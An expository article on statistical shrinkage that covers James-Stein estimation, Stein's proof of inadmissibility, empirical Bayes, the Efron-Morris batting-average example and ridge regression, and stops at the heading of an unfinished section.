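# Why shrinking estimates toward zero improves prediction when signals are weak: from James-Stein to high-dimensional ridge regression

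## What shrinkage does to prediction error

Shrinkage means moving an estimate toward a fixed point, usually zero or an overall average, by an amount that depends on how noisy the data are. An analyst who measures a school's effect on test scores at 0.30 and reports 0.24 has shrunk the measurement by a fifth. Shrinking a measurement that is right on average introduces bias, but Charles Stein proved in 1956 that it can lower the total error when an analyst estimates three or more quantities at once, whatever their true values. Ridge regression has applied the same idea to regression coefficients since 1970. Economists now routinely shrink their estimates of the effects of teachers, hospitals and neighbourhoods, as *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) describes. Shrinkage can reduce error more when the signal is weaker relative to the noise.

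### One noisy measurement

Suppose a quantity has the true value θ, and a measurement of it returns X, which is θ plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Statisticians usually score an estimate of θ by its squared error, the square of the difference between the estimate and θ. The *risk* of an estimate is its average squared error over imagined repetitions of the measurement.

Risk is squared bias plus variance. The *bias* of an estimate is the difference between its average over repetitions and the truth, and its *variance* is its average squared distance from its own average. The raw measurement X has no bias, so its risk is its variance, σ². An estimate that is always zero, whatever the data, has no variance and a bias of −θ, so its risk is θ².

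Between these extremes lie the estimates cX, with c somewhere from 0 to 1. The error of cX is

cX − θ = c(X − θ) − (1 − c)θ,

where c(X − θ) is the noise, scaled down, and (1 − c)θ is a fixed shortfall. Square this and average it. The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero, which leaves

risk of cX = c²σ² + (1 − c)²θ².

Obenchain (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Ridge Regression*, goes through the minimisation. The derivative with respect to c is 2cσ² − 2(1 − c)θ², which is zero at

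c = θ²/(θ² + σ²),

and the risk at that point is c times σ². Take θ = 1 and σ = 3, a measurement whose typical error is three times the size of the thing it measures:

| Factor c | Variance | Squared bias | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the raw measurement) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.1 (the best factor) | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 0 (always answer zero) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

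Always estimating zero gives one-ninth the error of using X as the estimate. The best shrinkage factor lowers the error by only a further 10%, so nearly all of the improvement over X comes from removing noise and very little from the information in X. With signals this weak, an estimate can have far less error than X and still do worse than always estimating zero.

Some shrinkage always helps. Shrinking the raw measurement X by a small fraction e lowers the variance by about 2eσ² and adds only e²θ² of squared bias, which is far smaller when e is small enough. This holds for any finite θ and any amount of noise. The best amount of shrinkage depends on the *signal-to-noise ratio*, here s = θ²/σ². Multiplying X by s/(1 + s) minimizes the risk, cutting it by a share 1/(1 + s). In the table, s is 1/9 and the reduction is 90%. If instead θ = 3 and σ = 1, the best factor is 0.9 and the risk is 0.9,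 against 1 for the raw measurement. Shrinkage still helps in that case, but few people would bother with it for a 10% reduction.

### Finding the factor

The best shrinkage factor depends on θ, which is unknown, so Obenchain calls the optimally shrunken value a "non-estimator."

Guessing a shrinkage factor c is risky because a fixed c beats the raw measurement X only while θ²/σ² is below (1 + c)/(1 − c). With σ = 3 and c = 0.1, θ must be within about 3.3 of zero. If θ were 10, the shrunken estimate would have a risk of about 81, against 9 for X. The raw measurement has risk σ² whatever the value of θ, and for a single quantity no other rule has a smaller worst-case risk. Someone who cares about one particular number and wants protection against a large error therefore has a decent argument for not shrinking it.

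On average X² equals θ² + σ², so X² − σ² is an unbiased estimate of the missing θ². But for θ = 1, σ = 3 and normally distributed noise, this estimate is too noisy to use for choosing a factor. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 14, and it is negative in roughly two repetitions out of three.

Now suppose a researcher measures 10,000 quantities once each, with the same noise. If the squares of the true values average 1, then the average of X² − 9 has mean 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.14, which places the best common factor between about 0.09 and 0.11. The researcher still knows hardly anything about any one quantity, but the best common factor depends only on the average squared true value, which can be estimated well from all 10,000 measurements.

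For k quantities, sums replace the single terms, so the total risk is c²kσ² plus (1 − c)² times the sum of the squared true values. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives this formula for σ = 1. Kasy (2025), in *Shrinkage in the Normal means model*, describes the best factor as the "signal to (signal plus noise) ratio" and estimates it as 1 minus the ratio of the noise variance to the average squared measurement. The James-Stein estimator is this rule with a small correction for the number of quantities.

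Shrinkage can be severe, as a genetic example in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (Efron, 2023) shows. Each of 6,033 genes has a score for the difference in its activity between prostate cancer patients and control subjects. Noise alone would give the scores a variance of 1, and their actual variance is 1.289. That leaves 0.289 for real differences, so the common factor is 0.289/1.289, or 0.224, and a striking score of 5 shrinks to 1.1. A single factor suits these data poorly, since most of the genes probably have no effect and a few may have a large one. Efron also fits a more flexible rule, which shrinks a score of 4 to about 2.6, compared with 0.9 under the common factor.

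Hull and Kolesár work with a stronger signal, the effects of 86 elementary schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, on test scores. Their raw estimates have a standard deviation of 0.121, in units of the spread of student scores. After accounting for noise, they estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.109. Each school gets its own shrinkage factor because the data measure some schools more precisely than others. The average factor is 0.809, and the estimated reduction in mean squared error is 24%. For middle schools the average factor is closer to one, at 0.938, but the estimated reduction is 55%, because a few of the raw estimates are very noisy and the method shrinks those heavily.

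These savings are averages, and the estimates for some schools get worse. Hull and Kolesár show that shrinkage raises the risk for any school whose true effect lies more than √(2 + r) standard deviations from the mean, where r is the noise variance divided by the variance of the true effects. For the elementary schools, the threshold is about 1.5 standard deviations, and one school in seven or eight would lie beyond it if true effects were normally distributed. With noise variance nine times the signal variance, as in the table above, the threshold is 3.3, and hardly any true effects lie that far from the mean. Weak signals therefore make shrinkage safer as well as more useful, as long as the true values have no extreme outliers.

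### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the everyday form of this effect. Francis Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) compared the heights of 928 adult children with the average heights of their 205 pairs of parents. Tall parents had tall children, but the children were only two-thirds as far from the population average as their parents. Galton thought that more distant ancestors, who were closer to average height, diluted the parents' contribution.

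Galton also read the same table in the other direction and found that the parents of an unusually tall person deviate from the average only one-third as much as that person does. Parents do not inherit height from their children, so ancestry cannot be the general explanation. *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (Senn, 2011) treats the effect as statistical, one that can appear wherever people take repeated measurements, and illustrates it with simulated blood pressures for 1,000 people on two occasions. Nobody receives any treatment and the population as a whole does not change, but the 285 people whose first reading counts as high average more than 2 mmHg lower on the second. Some of them had high first readings partly by chance, which need not recur in the second. The two readings have a correlation of just under 0.8 and about the same spread, so the best straight-line forecast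 of someone's second reading is a shrunken estimate that keeps a little under 80% of the first reading's distance from the average.

Stigler (1990), in *The 1988 Neyman Memorial Lecture*, argued that Stein's result, which had struck many statisticians as a paradox, becomes "transparent" from Galton's point of view. In Kasy's account of the argument, the true values θ are plotted against their measurements X. The line that predicts X from θ has a slope of one because the noise averages to zero, and using it in reverse to estimate θ gives X itself. But the task is to predict θ from X, and the line for that has a slope of signal divided by signal plus noise, which is always below one. The argument holds even if the true values are fixed, unrelated numbers rather than draws from a probability distribution.

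### From single numbers to regressions

In a regression the unknown quantities are coefficients. The linear model has n observations of an outcome y and, for each observation, the values of p regressors:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + noise,

where the noise again has variance σ². Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients that minimise the squared error on the data in hand. If the regressors have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated with each other, the predictable part of y has variance ‖β‖², the sum of the squared coefficients, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is ‖β‖²/σ². An SNR of 0.1 means that even someone who knew every coefficient exactly could account for only one eleventh of the variance of the outcome.

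When the regressors are uncorrelated in the sample too, each OLS coefficient is simply a noisy measurement of the true one, with noise variance σ²/n, and the calculation for a single number carries over. The noise in all p coefficients together is pσ²/n, and the best common factor is

SNR/(SNR + γ), with γ = p/n.

The *aspect ratio* γ is the number of regressors per observation. A signal can therefore be weak for estimation because the regressors have little to do with the outcome or because there are too many of them for the amount of data. With an SNR of 0.1 and 100 observations, the best factor is two-thirds for 5 regressors and one-sixth for 50. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients to the least-squares criterion, is one way to apply such a factor.

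### Three kinds of error

A fitted regression's prediction error depends on the data used to test it. *Training error* is the average squared error on the data used to fit the regression. *In-distribution error* is the expected squared error on new data from the same distribution, and *out-of-distribution error* is the expected squared error on new data from a different one. Even perfect coefficients can't predict the noise in a new outcome, so it is often convenient to subtract the error due to that noise and call the remainder the *excess error*.

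Training error is too optimistic because, as the lecture notes *Error and Validation* point out, the analyst chose the fit to suit the same data. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) gives formulas for OLS when the linear model is correct and the regressors are normally distributed. With 100 observations and 50 regressors, the training error is 0.5σ², half the error from predicting with the true coefficients, and the in-distribution error is about 2.02σ². (The paper uses "in-sample" error for a third quantity, the error for new outcomes at the old regressor values, which is 1.5σ² here.) Part of the extra error comes from chance correlations among the regressors in a sample of this size, which make some combinations of coefficients very hard to estimate. In simulations with heavier-tailed regressors, Rosset and Tibshirani found a larger increase in error than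 the formula predicts.

The *zero predictor* ignores all the regressors and always predicts zero. At an SNR of 0.1, its average error is 1.1σ² on both the training data and new data. OLS has a lower training error, 0.5σ², but a higher error on new data, 2.02σ². An analyst who chose the amount of shrinkage by training error would choose none at any SNR, because OLS minimises training error by construction.

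In-distribution error avoids this problem, but it assumes that future data will follow the same distribution as the sample. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) distinguishes two ways this assumption can fail. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the regressors changes but their relation to the outcome does not. The target coefficients stay the same, but errors in the coefficients on regressors that now vary more widely add more to prediction error. Under *regression shift*, the relation itself changes, so the coefficients the analyst has been estimating no longer apply.

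If the true value changes between the measurement and the forecast, the best shrinkage factor changes too. In the single-measurement example, with σ = 3 and θ = 1, the best factor is 0.1 if θ stays at 1. If θ rises to 2 by the time of the forecast, the best factor is 0.2. If θ drops to zero, the best factor is zero, and if θ changes sign, the best factor is negative. A forecaster cannot tell which case holds from the old measurements alone, however many there are.

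## 1956 to 1961: Stein's proof and the James-Stein estimator

Shrinking by a fixed factor does worse than using the raw measurements when the true values are large, and before 1956 statisticians expected every alternative to the raw measurements to do worse for some true values. In the problem they considered, an analyst measures each of p unknown quantities θ₁, …, θₚ once, with independent, normally distributed noise of variance σ². If the analyst uses the measurement vector X as the estimate, the risk, which is the expected total squared error of the p estimates, is pσ² whatever the true values are. When each measurement is the average of a sample, X is the usual vector of sample means.

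An estimator is *admissible* if no other estimator has risk at least as low for every θ and strictly lower for some θ. If such an estimator exists, it *dominates* the first, which is then *inadmissible*. Admissibility is a weak requirement. Even the estimator that always answers zero meets it, because any other estimator with no error at θ = 0 must also always answer zero. An inadmissible estimator is hard to defend, because another one does at least as well for every θ and better for some.

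By 1951 several researchers had proved that X is admissible for a single quantity. Brown and Zhao (2012), in *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage*, write that statisticians had "firmly conjectured" the same for any number of quantities. They add that Erich Lehmann, who had worked on the question, was "stunned with disbelief" when Charles Stein told him otherwise. Stein had also believed the conjecture. According to Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown’s Work on Admissibility*, he found the opposite after failing to extend the admissibility proof to three quantities.

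### The theorem and the formula

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that X is admissible for one or two quantities and inadmissible for three or more. With σ = 1, his rival was

(1 − b/(a + ‖X‖²))X,

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. It dominates X if b is small enough and a is large enough. Stein gave no recommended values and did not consider the result ready for practical use. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, supplied an explicit formula, now called the James-Stein estimator:

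(1 − (p − 2)σ²/‖X‖²)X.

With ten quantities and σ = 1, the factor is 0.5 if the squared measurements add up to 16, and 0.99 if they add up to 800. Unlike a fixed factor, it shrinks the measurements proportionally less when they are large.

### Why the measured vector is too long

Noise makes the vector of measurements longer, on average, than the vector of true values:

E‖X‖² = ‖θ‖² + pσ².

If 100 quantities all equal 1 and are measured with σ = 3, their true squared length is 100, but their measured squared length averages 1,000. When p is large, an analyst can estimate ‖θ‖² well by subtracting pσ² from ‖X‖², as in the earlier example of 10,000 quantities. Stein observed that the analyst is then practically sure that θ lies inside a certain sphere around the origin, but the usual estimate lies outside it.

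Pulling X to the surface of that sphere helps, but pulling it further in is better. Brown and Zhao explain why with a right triangle. Only one of the p directions points along θ, so most of the noise moves X perpendicular to θ, by about σ√(p − 1). The best estimate on the line from the origin through X is the point nearest to θ. For a typical X, that point is X multiplied by 1 − (p − 1)σ²/‖X‖².

The picture is not a proof. For any number of quantities, if θ is far enough from the origin, X is longer than θ only about half the time. By the same triangle argument, shrinking would also help with two quantities, but Stein had proved that no estimator dominates X in that case.

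### The proof of dominance

The short modern proof uses an identity that Stein published later, now called Stein's lemma. Brown and Zhao credit the method to his papers of 1973 and 1981, the second of which is *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*. Set σ = 1. For any smooth function g that does not grow too fast,

E[(Xᵢ − θᵢ)g(X)] = E[∂g/∂Xᵢ].

To see this, let φ be the normal density of Xᵢ. Its derivative is φ′(x) = −(x − θᵢ)φ(x), so the left-hand side is −∫gφ′. Integration by parts moves the derivative onto g, and the boundary terms vanish because φ decays so quickly. The identity is useful because it replaces an expression containing the unknown θᵢ with one containing only the derivative of g, which the analyst chose.

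Now write the estimate as X − h, where h = CX/‖X‖² and C is a constant to choose later. Expanding the square gives

risk = E‖X − θ‖² − 2E[(X − θ)·h] + E‖h‖².

The first term is p, and the last is C²E[1/‖X‖²]. Stein's lemma handles the middle term, one component at a time. The derivative of Xᵢ/‖X‖² with respect to Xᵢ is

1/‖X‖² − 2Xᵢ²/‖X‖⁴,

and adding this up over all p components gives p/‖X‖² − 2/‖X‖², or (p − 2)/‖X‖². The middle term is therefore −2C(p − 2)E[1/‖X‖²], and

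risk = p − [2C(p − 2) − C²] E[1/‖X‖²].

The bracket is positive for any C between 0 and 2(p − 2), a range that is empty unless p is at least 3. It is largest at C = p − 2, the James-Stein choice, which leaves

risk = p − (p − 2)² E[1/‖X‖²].

Since 1/‖X‖² is always positive, the risk is below p for every θ. The proof requires h to be smooth, but h grows without bound as X approaches zero. We can fix this by adding a small constant to ‖X‖² in the denominator, then letting the constant go to zero. The result still holds in the limit because the average of 1/‖X‖² is finite when p is at least 3.

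The argument does not assume that the true values are random or similar to each other. A derivation from the 1970s does, and it estimates the amount of shrinkage from the data.

### How much it gains

James and Stein showed that E[1/‖X‖²] equals the average of 1/(p − 2 + 2K), where K is a Poisson random variable with mean ‖θ‖²/2. The average of a reciprocal is never below the reciprocal of the average, so

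risk ≤ p − (p − 2)²/(p − 2 + ‖θ‖²).

For ten quantities with σ = 1, the bound compares as follows with the raw measurements and with the best common factor, which an analyst could use only by knowing ‖θ‖²:

| ‖θ‖² | Raw measurements | James-Stein, at most | Best common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.44 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.41 | 9.09 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.94 | 9.90 |

The bound is exact in the first row and slightly overstates the risk in the second, where the true risk is about 6.2. James-Stein always reduces the risk, by 80% when there is no signal but by well under 1% when the average squared true value is 100 times the noise variance. With signals that strong, the unshrunk estimates are almost as accurate.

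Not knowing the best factor adds at most 2 to the total risk, whether there are ten quantities or 10,000. James and Stein's calculations show why. They split the error into a part along X and a part at right angles to it. Rescaling X doesn't change the second part, and their rule keeps the average square of the first part at or below 2. With 1,000 quantities and no signal, the total risk falls from 1,000 to 2.

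X is inadmissible even though it has the smallest possible worst-case risk. The blog post *Stein's Paradox* explains that the James-Stein risk rises toward p as ‖θ‖ grows but never reaches it, so the two estimators have the same worst-case risk.

The formula requires σ², which analysts rarely know. If they have a separate estimate of it, based on d degrees of freedom, James and Stein's version of the rule keeps a fraction d/(d + 2) of the gain, or five-sixths for d = 10. Stein noted that without any separate information on the variance, the raw measurements are admissible again. Some colleagues also suspected that the result depended on using squared error, which grows without limit as estimates get worse. James and Stein proved that the result also holds for measures of error that level off, although they had no explicit formula to recommend for those measures.

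### Why three quantities

Brown and Zhao's geometry shows that the critical number comes from a balance of gains and losses. Suppose θ is far from the origin and σ = 1. The rule with constant C moves X toward the origin by about C/‖θ‖. This shrinks the noise in the p − 1 directions perpendicular to θ, which reduces the expected squared error by about 2C/‖θ‖² in each.

Along the direction of θ, the rule does harm. It moves a short X further than a long one, so it cuts most when noise has already left the measurement too short. That costs about 2C/‖θ‖², and the shift itself adds a squared bias of C²/‖θ‖². The net gain is

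[2C(p − 1) − 2C − C²]/‖θ‖² = [2C(p − 2) − C²]/‖θ‖²,

with the same bracket as in the proof. For two quantities, the saving in the single sideways direction only cancels the loss along θ, and the squared bias remains. A third quantity adds a second sideways direction, and a small C then gives a net gain.

This accounting covers only one family of rules. Lawrence Brown found a deeper reason in 1971 by connecting admissibility to Brownian motion, the path of a particle that takes tiny random steps in all directions. According to the lecture notes *Brownian motion*, a particle on a plane keeps coming back close to any given point forever. In three or more dimensions, it eventually drifts away for good. By the formula in Johnstone's review, a particle that starts two units from the centre of a ball of radius one has a 50% chance of ever reaching the ball in three dimensions, and is certain to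 reach it in two. Brown proved that X is admissible in exactly those dimensions where the particle keeps coming back.

An admissible estimator must be nearly optimal, in a precise sense, for someone whose beliefs about θ form a probability distribution. X is optimal for someone who finds all values of θ equally plausible, but no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite space. The nearest substitute is a distribution that is almost flat around the origin and fades out far away. X falls short of optimal for this distribution by an amount that depends on how steeply the weights fall, added up over the whole space. In one or two dimensions, the weights can fall so gradually that this shortfall shrinks toward zero. In three or more, there is so much distant space that the shortfall stays above a fixed minimum however gradually the weights fall.

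The penalty for fading the weights is smallest when the weight at each point depends on the chance that a random walk starting there reaches the central ball before it reaches a distant outer boundary. If the walk is certain to return to the ball, these chances all rise toward one as the boundary moves outward, so the weights flatten and the penalty shrinks to zero.

The split between two and three dimensions also occurs beyond normal noise and squared error. Brown showed in 1966 that, for many noise distributions and measures of error, the usual estimator is admissible for one quantity and inadmissible for three or more, and a 1974 paper with Martin Fox settled the case of two. The result for three or more holds even when error is measured by the largest single error among the p estimates, where Stein had thought that "little or no improvement" might be possible. But Johnstone describes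 a 1980 paper in which Brown let the weight on each error depend on the true value. The number of quantities at which X becomes inadmissible then changes, and with some weights X is admissible for any number of quantities.

### Beating James-Stein

When ‖X‖² is below (p − 2)σ², the James-Stein shrinkage factor is negative, so the estimator reverses the sign of every measurement. With ten quantities and no signal, this happens in about 37% of repetitions. The *positive-part* estimator replaces a negative factor with zero, and Alvin Baranchik proved in 1964 that it dominates the original. In the same example, it reduces the risk from 2 to about 1.26. The correction matters mostly for weak signals, since a negative factor is very unlikely when the true values are large.

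The positive-part estimator is also inadmissible, because its shrinkage factor has a kink where it reaches zero and admissible estimators in this problem must be smooth. *Some notes on improving upon the James-Stein estimator* describes a family of smooth rules that all improve on James-Stein. The family ranges from an admissible estimator to the positive-part estimator.

Recent work has found simpler rules that beat the original. Maruyama and Takemura (2025), in *A new perspective on dominating the James–Stein estimator*, prove that, for a broad class of smooth rules, a comparison at θ = 0 is enough: a rule that does at least as well as James-Stein there does so for every θ. An earlier criterion from 1994 had excluded rules whose shrinkage approaches the James-Stein amount only slowly as ‖X‖² grows. The new one admits some of these, including a rule that just adds 1 to the denominator:

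(1 − (p − 2)/(‖X‖² + 1))X.

This estimator belongs to the family that Stein used in 1956, with a = 1 and b = p − 2. For three quantities with no signal, its risk is about 1.88, compared with 2 for James-Stein and 1.60 for the positive-part version.

The add-one rule can still reverse signs. Maruyama and Takemura (2026), in *Improving the James–Stein estimator via q-number shrinkage*, avoid this with the factor

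1/(1 + r + r² + … + rᵐ), where r = (p − 2)/‖X‖².

It is smooth and always between zero and one. Sums of this form are known as *q-numbers*, and a more general formula extends the factor to values of m that are not whole numbers. As m goes to infinity, the factor turns into that of the positive part. The paper proves that the rule dominates James-Stein for any p from 3 up, provided m is at least 0.95√(p − 2). For ten quantities m = 3 is enough, and the four factors are:

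| ‖X‖² | James-Stein | Positive part | Add one (2025) | q-number, m = 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The rules differ only when the measurement vector is shorter than noise alone would make it, or barely longer. The 2026 theorem concerns the original James-Stein estimator and does not establish that the smooth rule has an advantage over the positive-part estimator. At θ = 0 the smooth rule has no such advantage, because its risk there keeps falling as m increases and the rule approaches the positive-part estimator. The argument for the smooth rule is that it never sets a whole group of estimates to exactly zero, which Maruyama and Takemura consider more natural for some signal-processing problems.

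### Can unrelated quantities inform each other?

The theorem holds even when the quantities are unrelated. *Stein's Paradox* uses the example of the mass of the moon, the price of coffee and the temperature in Rome. It seems absurd that a measurement of the moon could improve an estimate of the price of coffee, and many people at first think the theorem must contain a trick.

The guarantee covers only the sum of the squared errors, so the estimate of any one quantity, such as the price of coffee, does not reliably improve. Stein wrote in the 1956 paper that for someone who wants just one of the quantities, the others "cannot make our task any easier". The other measurements do provide information about the length of the whole vector, which is enough to choose a factor that lowers the total squared error.

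James-Stein can make the estimate of an individual quantity much worse. Stein worked out a bad case in which one true value is large and the rest are zero. With 100 quantities, σ = 1 and the one large value equal to 10, James-Stein multiplies each measurement by about one-half. The squared error for the large value is then about 25, instead of 1 for the raw measurement. The other 99 have a combined error of about 25, instead of 99, so the total still falls by half. A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows a milder case with ten quantities. Nine have true values between −0.81 and 1.89, and James-Stein improves the estimates of all nine. The tenth has a true value of 4, and its average squared error rises from 1.08 to 2.04. The total falls from 10.12 to 8.13.

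Whether the total error matters depends on who bears the errors. A school district that wants accurate estimates across all its schools may care about the total, but the head of one exceptional school has good reason to object. For the moon, coffee and Rome, it is hard to think of anyone who would want to add the errors together. The errors have different units, so the analyst would first have to divide each one by the standard deviation of its noise. A one-standard-deviation error about the moon would then count as much as one about coffee.

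The gain in such a case would also be tiny. If three quantities each lie 100 noise standard deviations from zero, ‖θ‖² is 30,000, and James-Stein lowers the total risk from 3 to about 2.99997. The origin is arbitrary, so the analyst could gain much more by shrinking toward three good guesses instead, but that improvement would come mostly from knowing roughly where the answers lie.

When there are many quantities to estimate, Stein advised dividing them into groups, each still large, and shrinking each group by its own factor. This works better than a single factor when the groups differ appreciably in signal strength, and it keeps a few large values in one group from weakening the shrinkage of small values in another.

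## 1973 to 1977: learning the amount of shrinkage from the data

The proof that James-Stein beats the raw measurements gives little idea of where the formula comes from. In the 1970s Bradley Efron and Carl Morris explained the formula more simply. They assumed that the true values come from a normal distribution and used the measurements to estimate its spread. They also tried the method on data, most famously the batting averages of 18 baseball players.

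### James-Stein as empirical Bayes

Let k be the number of quantities (p in the previous section), and let the noise variance be 1. Suppose that the true values come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance A. Statisticians call this a *prior distribution*, because it describes the true values before anyone has measured them. Bayes' rule gives the average true value among all cases with the same measurement X:

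(1 − 1/(1 + A))X.

This estimate has the smallest expected squared error under this prior. The factor equals A/(1 + A), which is again signal divided by signal plus noise, so if A = 1, the best estimate is half the measurement.

An analyst who does not know A can estimate it. Each measurement is a normal true value plus normal noise, so its variance is 1 + A. The sum of the squared measurements, S, is then 1 + A times a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom, which is the sum of k squared standard normal variables. The reciprocal of such a variable averages 1/(k − 2) when k is at least 3, so

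E[(k − 2)/S] = 1/(1 + A).

Replacing the unknown 1/(1 + A) with (k − 2)/S gives the James-Stein estimator. S/k is an unbiased estimate of 1 + A, but its reciprocal, k/S, is too large on average as an estimate of 1/(1 + A). Using k − 2 instead of k removes this bias exactly.

Methods of this kind, which estimate the prior from the same data, are called *empirical Bayes*. The name comes from Herbert Robbins, who used it for studies with many parallel cases. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* jokes that Efron and Morris "hijacked" it in 1973. The chapter also gives the price of not knowing A. The total risk, averaged over the prior, rises from kA/(1 + A) to

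kA/(1 + A) + 2/(1 + A).

For ten quantities with A = 1, the risk rises from 5 to 6, compared with 10 for the raw measurements. With a much weaker signal, A = 1/9, it rises from 1 to 2.8, which is nearly three times the ideal risk but still far below 10.

Efron and Morris used the normal prior to prove Stein's theorem, although the theorem does not depend on that prior. They calculated the average risk under the prior for every value of A, and only one risk function can have all of those averages. A comment on the post *Stein's Paradox* outlines this argument.

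### Eighteen batting averages

A baseball player's batting average is his hits divided by his official attempts, or at-bats. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, took 18 players who each had 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season and predicted their averages for the rest of it. According to Albert (2024), in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium*, they wanted one extreme case, so they began with Roberto Clemente, a famously good hitter who was batting .400. They then searched the *New York Times* for others with exactly 45 at-bats, which made the noise in the players' averages roughly equal.

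Luck matters a great deal over 45 at-bats. The early average of a player whose true level is .265 has a standard deviation of about .066. The size of this noise depends on the true level, so Efron and Morris first converted each average y to X = √45 arcsin(2y − 1), which has a noise variance close to 1 for any realistic player. They then shrank the converted averages toward their own mean X̄:

X̄ + (1 − (k − 3)/V)(X − X̄),

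where V is the sum of squared deviations from X̄. The constant is k − 3 because the data now supply the target too, which uses up one quantity. V was about 19, and luck alone would have produced 17 on average. The players' early averages therefore differed barely more than those of 18 equally good players would have. The fraction (k − 3)/V came to 0.791, so each player kept only 0.209 of the deviation from the mean.

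The total squared error fell by a factor of 3.5, from 17.56 for the raw averages to 5.01, and the predictions improved for 15 of the 18 players. On the batting-average scale, Albert gives the totals as 0.077 and 0.022. Morris later calculated empirical Bayes intervals for the predictions. They were much shorter than the classical intervals but contained all 18 final averages, while the classical intervals contained 17.

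Most of the improvement came from discarding the early averages. Predicting the group mean for every player would have given a total error of about 5.7, calculated from the published figures. Similarly, in the first section's example of a weak signal, always answering zero was almost as good as the best shrinkage.

Eighteen players is a small sample, and the rest-of-season averages used as the true values are noisy themselves. Efron and Morris point out that the noise in those averages adds about the same error to every method, so the ratio of 3.5 is, if anything, too low.

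### Measurements with unequal noise

The basic formula assumes equal noise in every estimate, so the 1975 paper needed a more general version for its second example, on the parasitic infection toxoplasmosis. The data came from blood tests of 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. Each city's score measured how far its number of positive tests was above or below the number expected from the ages of the people tested, so a score of 0.2 means 20% more than expected. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0.039 to 0.304 because some cities had much smaller samples than others.

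If a city's score has noise variance D, the best estimate under the prior shrinks the score toward zero by the fraction D/(A + D). Efron and Morris estimated the prior variance A at 0.0122, with a slightly different value for each city in their final calculation. The city with the highest score, 0.293, also had the noisiest one, and its estimate fell to 0.035. The next city's score of 0.214 had very little noise, so its estimate fell only to 0.192. This put it first, a change in ranking that shrinking every score by the same factor could not produce.

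Nobody knew the true infection rates, so the expected errors had to be calculated from the model. At the estimated value of A, the raw scores have nearly five times the expected squared error of the shrunken ones. The ratio ranges from about seven to a little under two over the plausible values of A. These figures are weaker evidence than the baseball result because they hold only if the model is right.

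### The cost to unusual individuals

Clemente was one of the three players whose predictions got worse. James-Stein cut his average from .400 to .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. The raw average was too high by .054, and the shrunken one was too low by .056. Shrinking added only .002 to the error in this case, but it can add much more.

Suppose that one of k true values is t and all the others are zero. S is then about t² + k, and James-Stein pulls the large measurement toward zero by roughly kt/(t² + k). This shift is greatest at t = √k, where it equals √k/2. The squared error for the large value is then about k/4, compared with a risk of 1 for the raw measurement. With 100 quantities, that is about 25, as in Stein's bad case. For the 18 players, Efron and Morris put the worst possible risk for one player at 4.60 times that of the raw average.

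Their remedy was a *limited-translation* rule, which follows James-Stein but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from the measurement. In the baseball problem, a limit of 0.68 noise standard deviations keeps 80% of the average improvement and reduces the worst individual risk from 4.60 to 1.52. James-Stein had moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56 standard deviations.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | James-Stein | Limited translation | Rest of season |
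|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .329 | .298 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .259 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .194 | .200 |

The limit improved the prediction for Clemente but worsened the one for Thurman Munson. Munson started badly and then hit .316, so more shrinkage would have been better for him. The total error under this limit was about 5.8, slightly more than the error from predicting the group mean for everyone. A looser limit, which keeps about 90% of the average savings, reduced the total to about 4.5, lower than with full James-Stein. With only 18 players, these differences depend heavily on how a few of them happened to hit.

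Limiting how far shrinkage can move an estimate makes sense when the analyst cares about individuals but cannot say in advance which ones are unusual. Baseball fans already knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, so shrinking his estimate toward a better target would have been more useful than limiting how far it moved.

### Why statisticians held back

Efron and Morris had expected a rush of applications after 1961, but it did not come. They list four reasons. Statisticians distrusted the mathematical set-up, especially the use of total squared error, and found the rule hard to adapt to special cases in practice. They also had long and generally good experience with the usual estimates, and many felt that the gains could not be worth the trouble. John Tukey, one of the leading statisticians of the time, said at a 1972 meeting that the savings from a closely related method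 by Dennis Lindley would be no more than 10% in practical situations.

Limited translation only partly answers the objection about total error. Tukey's guess is about signal strength, because if the best common factor reduces error by at most 10%, the true differences have at least nine times the variance of the noise. That may well be true of many carefully designed experiments. But for the batting averages, the estimated signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.26, which implies a possible error reduction of 79%.

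Efron and Morris chose examples where they expected the method to do well, although they say they suppressed no negative results. They also accept that "blind application" of the method would gain little in most cases.

### A whole season of batters

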